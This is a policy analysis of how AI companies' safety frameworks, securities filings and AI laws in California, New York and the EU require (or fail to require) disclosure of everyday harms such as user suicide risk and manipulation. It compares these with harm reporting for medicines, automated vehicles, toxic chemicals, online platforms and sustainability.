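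Disclosing details is risky for companies because a figure can turn out to be wrong, and a frank account of an incident can help the people who are suing over it. Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". Jaworski and Sutton suggest that companies may rationally choose to be vague for such reasons, but they also mention innocent explanations, including boards that don't yet have the expertise or internal data to be specific.

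Official pressure to disclose can make risk warnings less informative. After the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) issued guidance on cybersecurity in 2011, companies began to warn of cyber risks regardless of how exposed they were. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research showing that the warnings then became worse at predicting which companies would suffer a breach.

There is a good case for leaving filings roughly as they are. They are written for investors, who could easily miss an important risk if it were listed among hundreds of minor incidents. A warning written before an event can name only the kind of harm, and a broad warning may cover harm that nobody foresaw. Legal liability also gives executives a reason to be careful, which makes an admission like SpaceX's more credible in a filing than in a blog post.

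This defense is weaker once the harm has happened, because the company then has facts to report. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred can mislead investors. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose adding AI risks to existing filings, modeled on the SEC's 2023 cyber rule, which requires companies to report a material cyber incident within four days. A similar rule for AI would get the costliest cases reported sooner, but most of the 307 incidents would probably still go unreported, since few of them cost the company enough to matter to its shareholders.

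## Which company policies and laws decide what gets reported?

Securities law makes companies disclose a harm mainly when it could cost shareholders money. Frontier companies also follow safety frameworks they write themselves, and a few AI laws have applied to them since 2025. Most of the rules in these frameworks and AI laws are about catastrophes. The main exception is a California law on chatbots and suicide.

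### What the companies' frameworks cover

In a safety framework, a company lists the dangerous abilities it looks for in its models, sets thresholds, and explains what it will do when a model crosses one. The best known are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI each have a second framework, written to comply with Californian and European law. OpenAI's is called the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

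| Framework | Subjects with thresholds | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI, automated research | Not included |
| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control, manipulation | Tiers of capability |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Removed in April 2025 |
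| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control | Listed, but with no tiers |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated research, misaligned AI | An "exploratory" threshold, with safeguards and a review before release |

Manipulation is the only societal harm for which any of the five has a threshold, and only in its most severe forms. None has a threshold for distress, discrimination, fraud, job loss or pollution.

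Anthropic says in its scaling policy that its usage policy and its research on societal impacts "address other concerns". On its Transparency Hub, a web page about its voluntary commitments, Anthropic says it also studies discrimination, child safety and elections, but it names no thresholds for them.

A threshold affects what a company publishes as well as what it does. Anthropic promises a report every three to six months on the catastrophic risks in its policy. In each one, it has to estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, explain why the benefits justify that risk, list noteworthy departures from the practices in its last report, and disclose every redaction. Anthropic makes no such promise about suicide and self-harm. It reported Mythos 5's worse answers on that subject, but this policy did not require it to.

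Even a threshold doesn't guarantee a particular response. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it plans to do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it can't commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. It argues that if one careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace.

### How OpenAI and Google parted ways on persuasion

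OpenAI's framework once tracked persuasion as a risk, along with cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. In the first version, from December 2023, OpenAI graded each of these four categories from "low" to "critical". It had also said it wouldn't release a model that posed more than a "medium" risk, as Fortune (2025) reported. As written, this policy would have prevented the release of a model that was too persuasive.

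OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025. It said in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would instead deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (a description of how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Some safety experts praised the new framework's clearer risk categories, but Mowshowitz objected in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that OpenAI was downgrading or excluding key risks.

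Google, by contrast, added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" five months later. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and severe harm could reasonably result. Google must then develop safeguards, test them, and write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must approve the safety case before Google releases the model publicly.

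Google runs experiments on people to find out how manipulative its models are. In one that Google DeepMind (2026) described in March, researchers recorded participants' attitudes, then randomly assigned each person to a model steered explicitly toward manipulation, a model steered less explicitly, or a comparison without AI. Afterwards, they measured participants' attitudes and behavior. They assessed both efficacy (whether the manipulation worked) and propensity (how readily the model tried it).

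This is much more than OpenAI promises, but the threshold is vague. Google doesn't say how many people must be affected or how large a change in belief is "substantial", so an outsider couldn't easily show that a model had crossed the threshold. Google may also count the extra risk from its own model as low if a rival's equally capable model is already public with weaker safeguards. In April 2026, Google added a lower level for weapons and misaligned AI to cover harm that is significant but not severe. It has no such level for manipulation, although most everyday cases of manipulation would fall there.

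OpenAI began covering manipulation again in May 2026, in its Frontier Governance Framework. European law is probably the reason, since the EU's code for AI developers names manipulation as a risk that companies must assess. The framework has a table of three tiers for the other risks but only a short paragraph on manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may address the risk better than testing before release.

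That argument is fairly strong for influence operations. One slanted article about a war does little damage by itself, but the same text posted from a thousand fake accounts might do much more, and a company can't distinguish these uses by testing the model. The argument is weaker when a chatbot manipulates the person using it, because a company can test for that beforehand, as Google does. Monitoring could have a threshold too. OpenAI could, for example, commit to a public review whenever an operation using its models reaches a certain category on the Breakout Scale. OpenAI was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework in August, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

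### Why a ban isn't a target

Companies leave most societal harms to their usage policies, which list what customers may not do with a model. Anthropic's policy, for instance, prohibits fraud and inciting violence.

Unlike a safety framework, which binds the company, a usage policy mainly binds the user. Whether criminals use Claude for 100 frauds in a month or 100,000, they have broken the same rule, and Anthropic hasn't necessarily broken any. A company could turn its ban on fraud into a target by promising, for example, that its model would write fake bank messages in fewer than one in 10,000 conversations. Readers could then check whether the company had met the target, but usage policies seldom contain such figures.

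They also do little about harm that occurs when nobody breaks a rule, such as dependence on a chatbot.

### California and New York

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, which helps explain why the laws focus on similar risks.

SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve conduct listed in the law, such as giving expert help with a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in a year, they wouldn't meet this definition, because each would be a separate incident and probably none would involve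 the listed conduct.

| Law | What companies must publish | What only officials receive |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A safety framework, and a transparency report for each new model | Reports of critical safety incidents, and assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company |
| RAISE Act | Information about safety protocols | Reports of safety incidents |
| EU AI Act and its code | Summaries of the safety framework and model reports, where these help to reduce systemic risk | Full frameworks and model reports, reports of serious incidents, and energy use on request |

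Under California's SB 53, a company can put its transparency report inside a system card, as the law firm Goodwin explains in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. SB 53 therefore gives them a legal reason to write chapters on weapons and loss of control, but not on self-harm or bias.

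Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and deaths or injuries from losing control of a model. The law, reproduced by CounselStack, requires the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use. Developers don't have to say how many people were hurt or what they changed afterwards, so a complete report could name a harm but fail the other two parts of the three-part test, measuring the harm and stating a response.

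The public won't see these reports because they are exempt from California's public records law, though officials can share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. Some secrecy is justified because a report might describe a weakness that others could exploit. From 2027, the emergency office must publish a yearly summary with anonymized totals, but only for incidents that the law defines as critical.

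SB 53 also prohibits false statements about catastrophic risks, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* notes. A company that exaggerated how well its chatbot responds to suicidal users would instead risk liability under consumer protection law.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have to report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. New York will therefore usually receive incident reports sooner than California, but the law adds little reporting on everyday harm.

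### The European Union

The EU AI Act covers more ordinary harms than either state law. Its duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. The European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later and can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Companies can show that they comply with the EU AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to sign the code and Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic commits to EU AI Code of Practice compliance*. Meta still has to obey the Act.

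The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this broadly enough to include large-scale damage to public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole, so mass distress among chatbot users could arguably qualify. The code is narrower in practice. Its signatories must always assess four risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others, but each company decides whether it has found any. OpenAI's framework lists only those four.

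The code's signatories must base their development and release decisions on whether systemic risks are acceptable, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). So if a company doesn't class harm to users' mental health as systemic, the code doesn't require it to decide how much of that harm is acceptable.

The duty to report serious incidents depends less on the company's own list. A serious incident can be the death of one person, serious harm to someone's health, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, if the AI led to it directly or indirectly. Under the code, a company must report a death within 10 days of learning that its model was involved, and serious harm to health within 15 days. The reports go to the EU's AI Office, so users don't see them, and it can be hard to prove that a chatbot contributed to a suicide. Still, someone outside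 the company should at least learn of individual cases.

The Act also requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption. Officials can ask for the figure, but developers don't have to publish it. Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore comply with the Act and still score near zero for environmental reporting in a study like the one by Reuel and colleagues.

### California's count of crisis referrals

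SB 243, California's law on companion chatbots, is the only one of these laws that requires a figure on distressed users to be published regularly. Operators must keep a protocol for responding to suicidal users, publish it on their websites, and refer those users to a crisis line. Every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

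Starting July 1, 2027, operators must report annually to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). Each operator must state how many crisis referrals it issued in the preceding calendar year and describe its protocols, without identifying any user. The office will post data from the reports online. The first reports should cover 2026, so a referral made in January 2026 will not be counted in public data until July 2027 at the earliest, about 18 months later.

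The number of referrals measures the company's response, and it is a poor guide to the size of the problem. The law doesn't require operators to report how many users they have, how many they identified as suicidal, or what happened to anyone after a referral. Two invented companies show the difficulty:

| Invented operator | Suicidal users | Share it detects | Referrals to each detected user | Referrals it reports |
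|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 90% | 1 | 450 |
| B | 1,500 | 10% | 3 | 450 |

Operator B has three times as many suicidal users and misses 1,350 of them, but the two operators would look identical in the state's data. If B improved its detection to 90 percent, it would report 4,050 referrals, and a careless reader might think its chatbot had become nine times as dangerous.

An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to count how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject, according to a California Legislature analysis. It would have required regular audits by an independent third party as well. Detection counts, like referral counts, depend on the quality of the detector, but with both, readers could have worked out how many detected cases led to a referral. The count of times the chatbot raised suicide would have been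 even more useful, because it concerned the product's own behavior.

It's also unclear how many frontier companies the law covers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee summarizes the law's definition of a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations, with several exemptions. ChatGPT and Claude can do all of that, but a later California Legislature analysis distinguishes "general-use models such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini" from apps marketed as companions, like Replika and Character.ai. A company could try to use that distinction to avoid reporting.

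Unusually, SB 243 lets people sue an operator that injures them by breaking the law, and a lawsuit may reveal internal figures that the annual report leaves out.

### Federal rules and the White House accord

*Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that no US federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behavior by their models. Older laws apply in some cases. In addition to the SEC's cyber rule, every state has a law that requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misrepresents its product's safety, including by concealing known dangers. Senators are considering a "duty of care" that would require AI companies to show they had taken reasonable steps to prevent harm.

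On the day that explainer came out, OpenAI disclosed six new safety incidents and a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The incidents involved misaligned models, so they don't fill the gap in reporting on everyday harm. OpenAI's incident response plan covers more kinds of events than the law requires it to report. Staff may learn of an event from a support ticket or the press, and the company then checks whether it has to tell anyone outside.

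The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

None of the steps announced on December 3 requires a company to publish a figure about harm. The steps could still cover societal harm if the January standards required auditors to check, for instance, how a company counts suicidal users or how quickly its staff read flagged conversations. If the standards cover only severe risks, auditors may have no reason to check these practices.

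### Who would have to disclose distress among users?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 percent of its weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning. The table shows whether each of these rules would require a company to disclose a figure like that, and whether it would require the company to disclose a single death linked to its chatbot.

| Rule | Share of users showing signs | A single death |
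|---|---|---|
| Companies' own frameworks | No | No |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | Only in unusual cases, such as loss of control |
| EU AI Act and its code | Only if the company treats it as a systemic risk, and then mostly to officials | Yes, to the AI Office |
| SB 243 | No, only the number of crisis referrals | No |
| US securities law | Only if it is material to investors | Only if it is material to investors |
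| Steps announced on December 3 | No | No |

OpenAI could therefore stop estimating the share of users in distress without breaking any of these rules. Publishing an estimate carries more legal risk than not publishing one. The FTC could pursue a company over a misleading figure, but to pursue a company that published nothing, it would have to treat the silence as concealment of a known danger. A cautious lawyer might well advise a company not to start making these estimates.

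## What has harm reporting in other sectors achieved?

The law requires drug makers, chemical plants and developers of driverless cars to report harm. Some of these requirements are decades old, so researchers have had time to study whether they made anyone safer.

### When disclosure works

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) compares 18 policies that require organizations to publish facts about risks or performance. According to the book, these policies work only if people can use the information in their decisions and the organization then notices what they do and reduces the harm. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) explains that governments tend to choose such policies when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical.

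A policy can change behavior without doing any good. For example, nutrition labels might lead shoppers to buy cookies with less sugar but more saturated fat, which wouldn't reduce heart disease.

People are most likely to use information that they value and understand, and that reaches them when they are making the decision. Los Angeles restaurants display a hygiene grade of A, B or C at the entrance, where customers can see it as they decide whether to eat there. US employers must give workers data sheets about hazardous chemicals, but workers in one study understood only about 60 percent of the contents, and even those who understand the sheets fully may be unable to change jobs.

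Fung and colleagues reviewed the research on eight of the policies in detail and rated three as highly effective: company accounts, restaurant grades and figures on mortgage lending by race. The mortgage figures worked partly because a second law makes US regulators consider how well a bank serves its local communities before they approve a merger. Community groups could use the figures while a bank was seeking approval, when it had the most reason to listen to them.

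Reporting failed in two other cases. US employers must give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs, but by then they have already made the decision. Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, but 87 percent of cardiologists in one survey said the figures had little or no influence on where they sent patients. More than half of the surgeons said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill people, who would have made their figures look worse.

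The restaurant grades may not deserve their rating. Fung and colleagues relied on research that found fewer hospital admissions for food poisoning after Los Angeles introduced the grades. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader reexamined that finding in 2019 and showed that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California shortly before the grades began. Admissions then also fell in neighboring counties that hadn't changed their grading. If such a simple and popular system has no clear effect on health, evidence that people like or read a disclosure isn't enough to show that it reduces harm.

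The next table sets out how six kinds of harm report work. The two for medicines complement each other.

| Report | Unit | Trigger or deadline | Denominator | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines in use, US | A suspected reaction in one patient | 15 days if serious and unexpected | None | Regulators look for patterns but don't verify every report |
| Medicines in trials | Harms in each treatment group | Publication of the trial | Patients in each group | Journal editors and reviewers |
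| Automated vehicles, US | A crash | Five days if severe, otherwise monthly | None required | The road safety regulator |
| Toxic chemicals, US | Pounds of each chemical a site releases | Yearly, above set amounts | None for people exposed | The environmental regulator, without systematic audits |
| Online platforms, EU | A risk to users or society | Yearly, and before high-impact new features | Monthly users, published separately | An outside auditor and the European Commission |
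| Sustainability, EU | An effect or risk the company judges material | Yearly | Varies by subject | An outside assurance firm |

### Medicines

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has for decades collected reports of side effects from medicines, medical devices, cosmetics and other products. Until recently, it processed about 6 million reports a year in seven separate databases. In March 2026, the FDA began moving all these reports into one public system that shows new ones in real time instead of quarterly.

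Patients, doctors and nurses can report a suspected reaction to the FDA or to the manufacturer. About 95 percent of reports come through manufacturers, according to an FDA presentation. Manufacturers are legally required to pass on the reports they receive, but the people who see a reaction mostly don't have to report it, so some reactions may never reach the manufacturer or the FDA.

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir, compared voluntary reports with the reactions researchers found when they monitored patients closely. The median estimate was that 94 percent of reactions went unreported. Severe reactions can go unreported too. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* recounts that over six years, Canada had 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which the skin detaches, and that only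 4 percent reached the national monitoring program.

*Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviews studies of why health workers underreport harmful drug reactions. These workers often thought that only severe reactions needed reporting, or didn't get round to it.

Because so much harm goes unreported, the number of reports is a very poor measure of it. If a drug causes 1,000 reactions a year and doctors report 6 percent of them, the regulator gets 60 reports. If a news story then prompts doctors to report 12 percent, the regulator gets 120, and the drug looks twice as dangerous even though it hasn't changed. The FDA warns users of its database that the reports can't be used to calculate rates, that some are duplicates, and that a report doesn't prove the drug caused the reaction.

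Analysts can partly make up for not knowing how many people took a drug by comparing reports with each other. If liver failure appears in 4 percent of the reports about one drug and 1 percent of the reports about all others, the ratio is 4, which is high enough to justify a closer look. The comparison can still mislead, because a lawsuit over liver failure would raise the ratio by itself.

These crude reports do lead to action. Meera Dhodapkar and colleagues traced 603 possible safety problems that the FDA identified from them between 2008 and 2019. By the end of 2021 the agency had resolved 68.5 percent, and 78 percent of the resolved cases led to regulatory action (Physician's Weekly, 2022), nearly always a change to the drug's label. In Europe, *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* found that 101 of 172 such signals led regulators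 to change a product's official information.

This is good evidence that the reports reach someone who can respond, and weaker evidence that patients benefit. A new warning helps only if doctors read it and prescribe differently. Outsiders also can't always tell whether the FDA was right. Published studies supported only about a third of its actions, according to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation. Dhodapkar and colleagues concluded that the agency was either relying on unpublished evidence or not investigating enough.

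Clinical trials supply the rates that these reports lack. The CONSORT guidelines, a checklist that many medical journals ask researchers to follow, have had a supplement on harms since 2004, updated in 2022. Under the supplement, researchers should report how they looked for harms, how many patients left the trial because of them, how many patients each figure is based on, and the absolute risk in each group. For example, if 12 of 400 patients on a drug had severe headaches and 4 of 400 on a placebo did, the drug seems to have caused about 8 of the 12 cases. The 2004 version criticized the phrase "generally well tolerated", which resembles the boilerplate in company filings.

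However, a trial can miss rare harms. If a side effect affects one patient in 1,000, there is a 67 percent chance that none of the 400 people taking the drug will have it. Voluntary reports are better at finding these harms because they draw on everyone who takes the drug after approval.

The guidance has improved reporting less than its clarity might suggest. In 2013, Hodkinson and colleagues reviewed studies of compliance and found that reporting of harms was still inconsistent and often poor. In a typical comparison of published papers with unpublished documents, 46 percent of the papers gave any information on side effects, against 95 percent of the documents. The researchers usually had the information, but it was often missing from the published paper.

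### Automated vehicles

In 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving. The order covers systems that drive the car by themselves and systems that steer and control the speed while a driver supervises. It applies if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

A company must report the crash even if another driver caused it, so it can't delay by arguing about blame. That time limit means the company must also report if a driver took over, or the system switched itself off, just before impact.

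Companies must report a self-driving car crash if it kills someone, sends someone to the hospital, sets off an airbag, leads to a vehicle being towed, involves someone such as a pedestrian or cyclist, or causes property damage above a threshold. The list of criteria is shorter for cars with driver assistance. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* explains that the agency applies stricter rules to more automated vehicles.

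NHTSA loosened the order in June 2025. Companies now had five days to report the most serious crashes, up from one, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Minor crashes of self-driving cars became exempt if they caused less than $1,000 of damage, according to the Automotive Service Association, a trade group. NHTSA also stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash unless they had different information. The longer deadline probably does little harm, because a report written after one day often lacks basic facts. The damage threshold is a greater loss to researchers, since minor crashes are more common than fatal ones and can reveal a fault sooner. The order was due to expire in April 2026, and the agency planned to propose a permanent rule, as Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* reported.

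The biggest flaw is older than these changes. Companies don't have to report how many vehicles they run or how far the vehicles travel, so the data can't show which company's cars are safer. Two invented operators illustrate the problem:

| Invented operator | Crashes reported | Miles driven | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 million | 2 |
| B | 20 | 2 million | 10 |

Operator A would get the worse headlines, although operator B's cars crash five times as often per mile. Some companies voluntarily publish the missing data. Waymo, for instance, publishes its mileage, which lets outsiders calculate its crash rate and compare it with the rate for human drivers. But a company with a bad rate has little reason to do the same.

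Differences in the cars' technology also distort the counts. A car that automatically sends crash data to its manufacturer will generate more reports than one whose manufacturer learns of a crash only if the owner complains. NHTSA therefore warns that the reports aren't statistically representative. Tesla's cars are among the best connected, yet in 2024 the agency found that Tesla mostly received data on crashes in which an airbag or similar device had deployed. Such crashes make up only about 18 percent of those reported to the police.

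Still, NHTSA used the reports as part of the evidence in its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot. During that investigation, in December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million US cars to add stronger warnings for inattentive drivers. The order also let NHTSA punish concealment. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco struck a woman whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports and later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission.

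Companies must tell NHTSA the software version, what happened in the crash, and whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for. They can ask NHTSA to withhold all three from the public, although anyone trying to work out why a car crashed would want them.

### Toxic chemicals

A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984. Two years later, the US Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory, which requires factories to report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release each year. The first figures, published in 1989, shocked the public and some executives. Because the law made senior managers sign the reports, some of them had to think about their company's total pollution for the first time. Several large companies soon announced plans to cut their toxic emissions, in some cases by 90 percent.

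Investors responded too. In 1995, the political scientist James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the first figures came out. In 1997, Konar and Cohen found that the 40 companies whose share prices had fallen most later reduced their emissions more than other companies in their industries did.

Advocates of disclosure hope for that sequence, but it isn't conclusive, because the companies whose share prices fell most may also have had the most room to improve or have faced more pressure from regulators. Fung and colleagues think regulators were the inventory's most important readers. Officials who had wanted stricter rules for years finally had figures to support them. Home buyers mostly ignored the data, and one study found almost no effect on house prices. Investors' reactions faded after the first round.

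Reported pollution fell substantially over the next decade. However, factories estimate their own releases, and nobody systematically audited the reports. Fung and colleagues describe "paper reductions", in which a company lowered its reported releases by changing its estimation method or definitions rather than by polluting less.

In 2006, Scott de Marchi and Hamilton compared factories' pollution reports with readings from government air monitors, and found that large reported drops didn't always match the change in the monitor readings. They also checked the first digits of the reported figures. In many sets of natural measurements, about 30 percent of the numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5 percent begin with 9. The monitor readings broadly followed that pattern, but the factories' figures for lead and nitric acid did not, which suggests that some factories guessed or made up their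 figures.

Measuring releases in pounds caused a different problem. A pound of a mild irritant counts the same as a pound of a potent carcinogen, and a release in a desert counts the same as one beside a school. Journalists still used the totals to name the "worst" polluters, which gave companies a reason to cut whatever weighed most. Some switched to chemicals that weren't necessarily less toxic. The inventory is the clearest example here of a published number changing what companies did, and also of companies improving the number more than they reduced the harm it was meant to represent.

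### Online platforms, now including ChatGPT

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess their "systemic risks" every year, take steps to reduce them, and pay for an independent audit. The European Commission enforces these duties and makes services update their user numbers at least every six months.

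On August 31, 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to the list, making it the first AI chatbot included. The required assessment covers illegal content, protection of minors, fundamental rights, elections, public security, and effects on users' mental and physical wellbeing (Hajdari, 2026, *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules*). It fits everyday harm much better than the AI laws that focus on catastrophes. OpenAI will have to address distress among its users in a formal document, although the DSA doesn't require it to report any particular figure.

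It is still uncertain how much of ChatGPT the law covers. The Commission classed it as a search engine, based on the 159 million people in the EU who used its search function each month. Most conversations about a user's state of mind don't involve a web search, so they may fall outside that classification. However, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) points out that a service must also assess risks from "related systems", and suggests that the chat function could qualify as one.

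The duties apply from January 2027, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. The first platforms under the DSA had to assess their risks by August 2023 but didn't publish the assessments until November 2024, after their auditors had finished. The same 15-month gap would put OpenAI's first public assessment in spring 2028.

Those early assessments disappointed many researchers. In March 2025, a coalition of civil society groups complained that the platforms gave little data to show whether their safeguards worked. The platforms also concentrated on what users post and wrote too little about their own designs, such as the systems that choose what people see. Each company used its own method and format, which made the assessments hard to compare. They had these weaknesses even though the platforms were legally required to produce them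 and paid auditors. AI companies' system cards have much the same weaknesses.

An auditor can check that a company followed its own method without judging whether the method was good. The company also chooses and pays the auditor, as companies do for financial accounts. But financial auditors can apply detailed standards developed over decades, and no comparable standard exists for assessing a platform's effect on teenagers' mental health.

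Harm reporting under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has achieved more through the regulator, the European Commission, than through the reports' ordinary readers. The DSA requires platforms to assess a feature before launch if it is likely to have a critical effect on their risks. In April 2024, TikTok launched a version of its app in France and Spain that rewarded people for watching videos, without first submitting an assessment. The Commission objected that the rewards might be addictive, especially for children, and that August TikTok promised to withdraw them from the EU permanently.

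The Commission has also criticized vague reporting. In preliminary findings in July 2025, it objected that the shopping site Temu had based its risk assessment on general information about the industry instead of details of its own marketplace. It fined Temu €200 million in May 2026 for failing to curb illegal goods. Hajdari reports that DSA fines now total about €870 million. The maximum fine is 6 percent of a company's worldwide revenue.

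Outside researchers may prove better readers than the public. Once vetted, they can request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. From 2027, researchers could ask OpenAI for data on how ChatGPT affects its users, if the Commission accepts that the chat function is covered.

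### Sustainability and double materiality

EU sustainability law uses double materiality, which means companies must report on a subject if it affects their finances or if they have a significant effect on people or the environment in that area. A data center in a dry region might have to report on water for both reasons, because it uses water that local people need and a drought could force it to shut down.

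Companies judge the severity of a harmful effect by how grave, how widespread, and how hard to put right it is. For harm that hasn't happened yet, they also consider how likely it is. None of these criteria depends on the company's size, so dangerous medical advice to 1,000 people is as severe at a giant company as at a small one.

The weak point is that the company makes the judgment. It is supposed to consult the people affected. An outside firm checks the report but gives only "limited assurance", which means it states that it found no sign of serious error. Auditors of financial accounts must go further and give a positive opinion that the figures are fair.

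The EU has cut these rules back sharply. The original plan would have covered about 50,000 companies. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to limit the rules to companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in annual revenue, which exempts the great majority. They also dropped a plan to move to the stricter kind of assurance. That same month, the EU's technical adviser proposed reporting standards with 61 percent fewer compulsory items.

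Businesses had complained about the cost, with some justification. A report with hundreds of items can obscure the few that matter, and a small supplier may spend more on consultants than anyone gains from its answers. Even so, the cuts fit a pattern Fung and colleagues noticed long ago, that disclosure rules tend to weaken over time unless an organized group of users defends them and some of the companies benefit too. Investors have defended financial reporting for 90 years, but communities near a factory or workers in its supply chain rarely have that kind of influence.

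The fuller EU reports are too new for anyone to have measured their effect, but there is some encouraging evidence from an older British rule. From 2013, companies listed in the UK had to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. Downar and colleagues found in 2021 that these companies' emissions fell by about 8 percent relative to similar European companies' emissions. They used independently verified figures from the EU's carbon market, so inaccurate reporting can't easily explain the fall.

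The emissions of individual plants were already public through the carbon market. The British rule required companies to add them up and report the total in a document that investors read. This supports the argument in *Full Disclosure* that where information appears can matter as much as whether it is public.

### Which features would work for AI?

The table lists the features that did most to make these reports specific or usable, and how well each suits harm from AI.

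| Feature | Best example | What it allowed | Fit with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trigger that doesn't depend on blame | Automated driving within 30 seconds of a crash | Prompt reports, before anyone settles the cause | Poor for harm that builds up slowly |
| A known product or site | Medicines and factories | Comparison of one drug or plant with others | Poor when nobody knows which model was involved |
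| A denominator | Patients in a trial | Rates instead of counts | Good, since companies can count users and conversations |
| A comparison group | Patients on a placebo | An estimate of what the product caused | Good for quick effects, poor for slow ones |
| An independent measurement | Air monitors | Detection of false reports | Good for data centers, poor for private conversations |
| A reader with power over the company | Bank regulators considering a merger | A reason for the company to respond | Good where a regulator has such power |
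| Information at the point of decision | Emissions in UK annual reports | Use by people who wouldn't have searched for it | Good for customers, poor for people who never chose the AI |

A car crash happens at a known time and place, and the car often records it. Dependence on a chatbot may develop over hundreds of conversations, none of which would look alarming alone. A reporting rule could set a threshold, such as a number of hours of use a day, but it would include some people who are fine and miss some who are dependent. Job loss can be even harder to identify, because when a company simply never advertises a job, there is no event to report.

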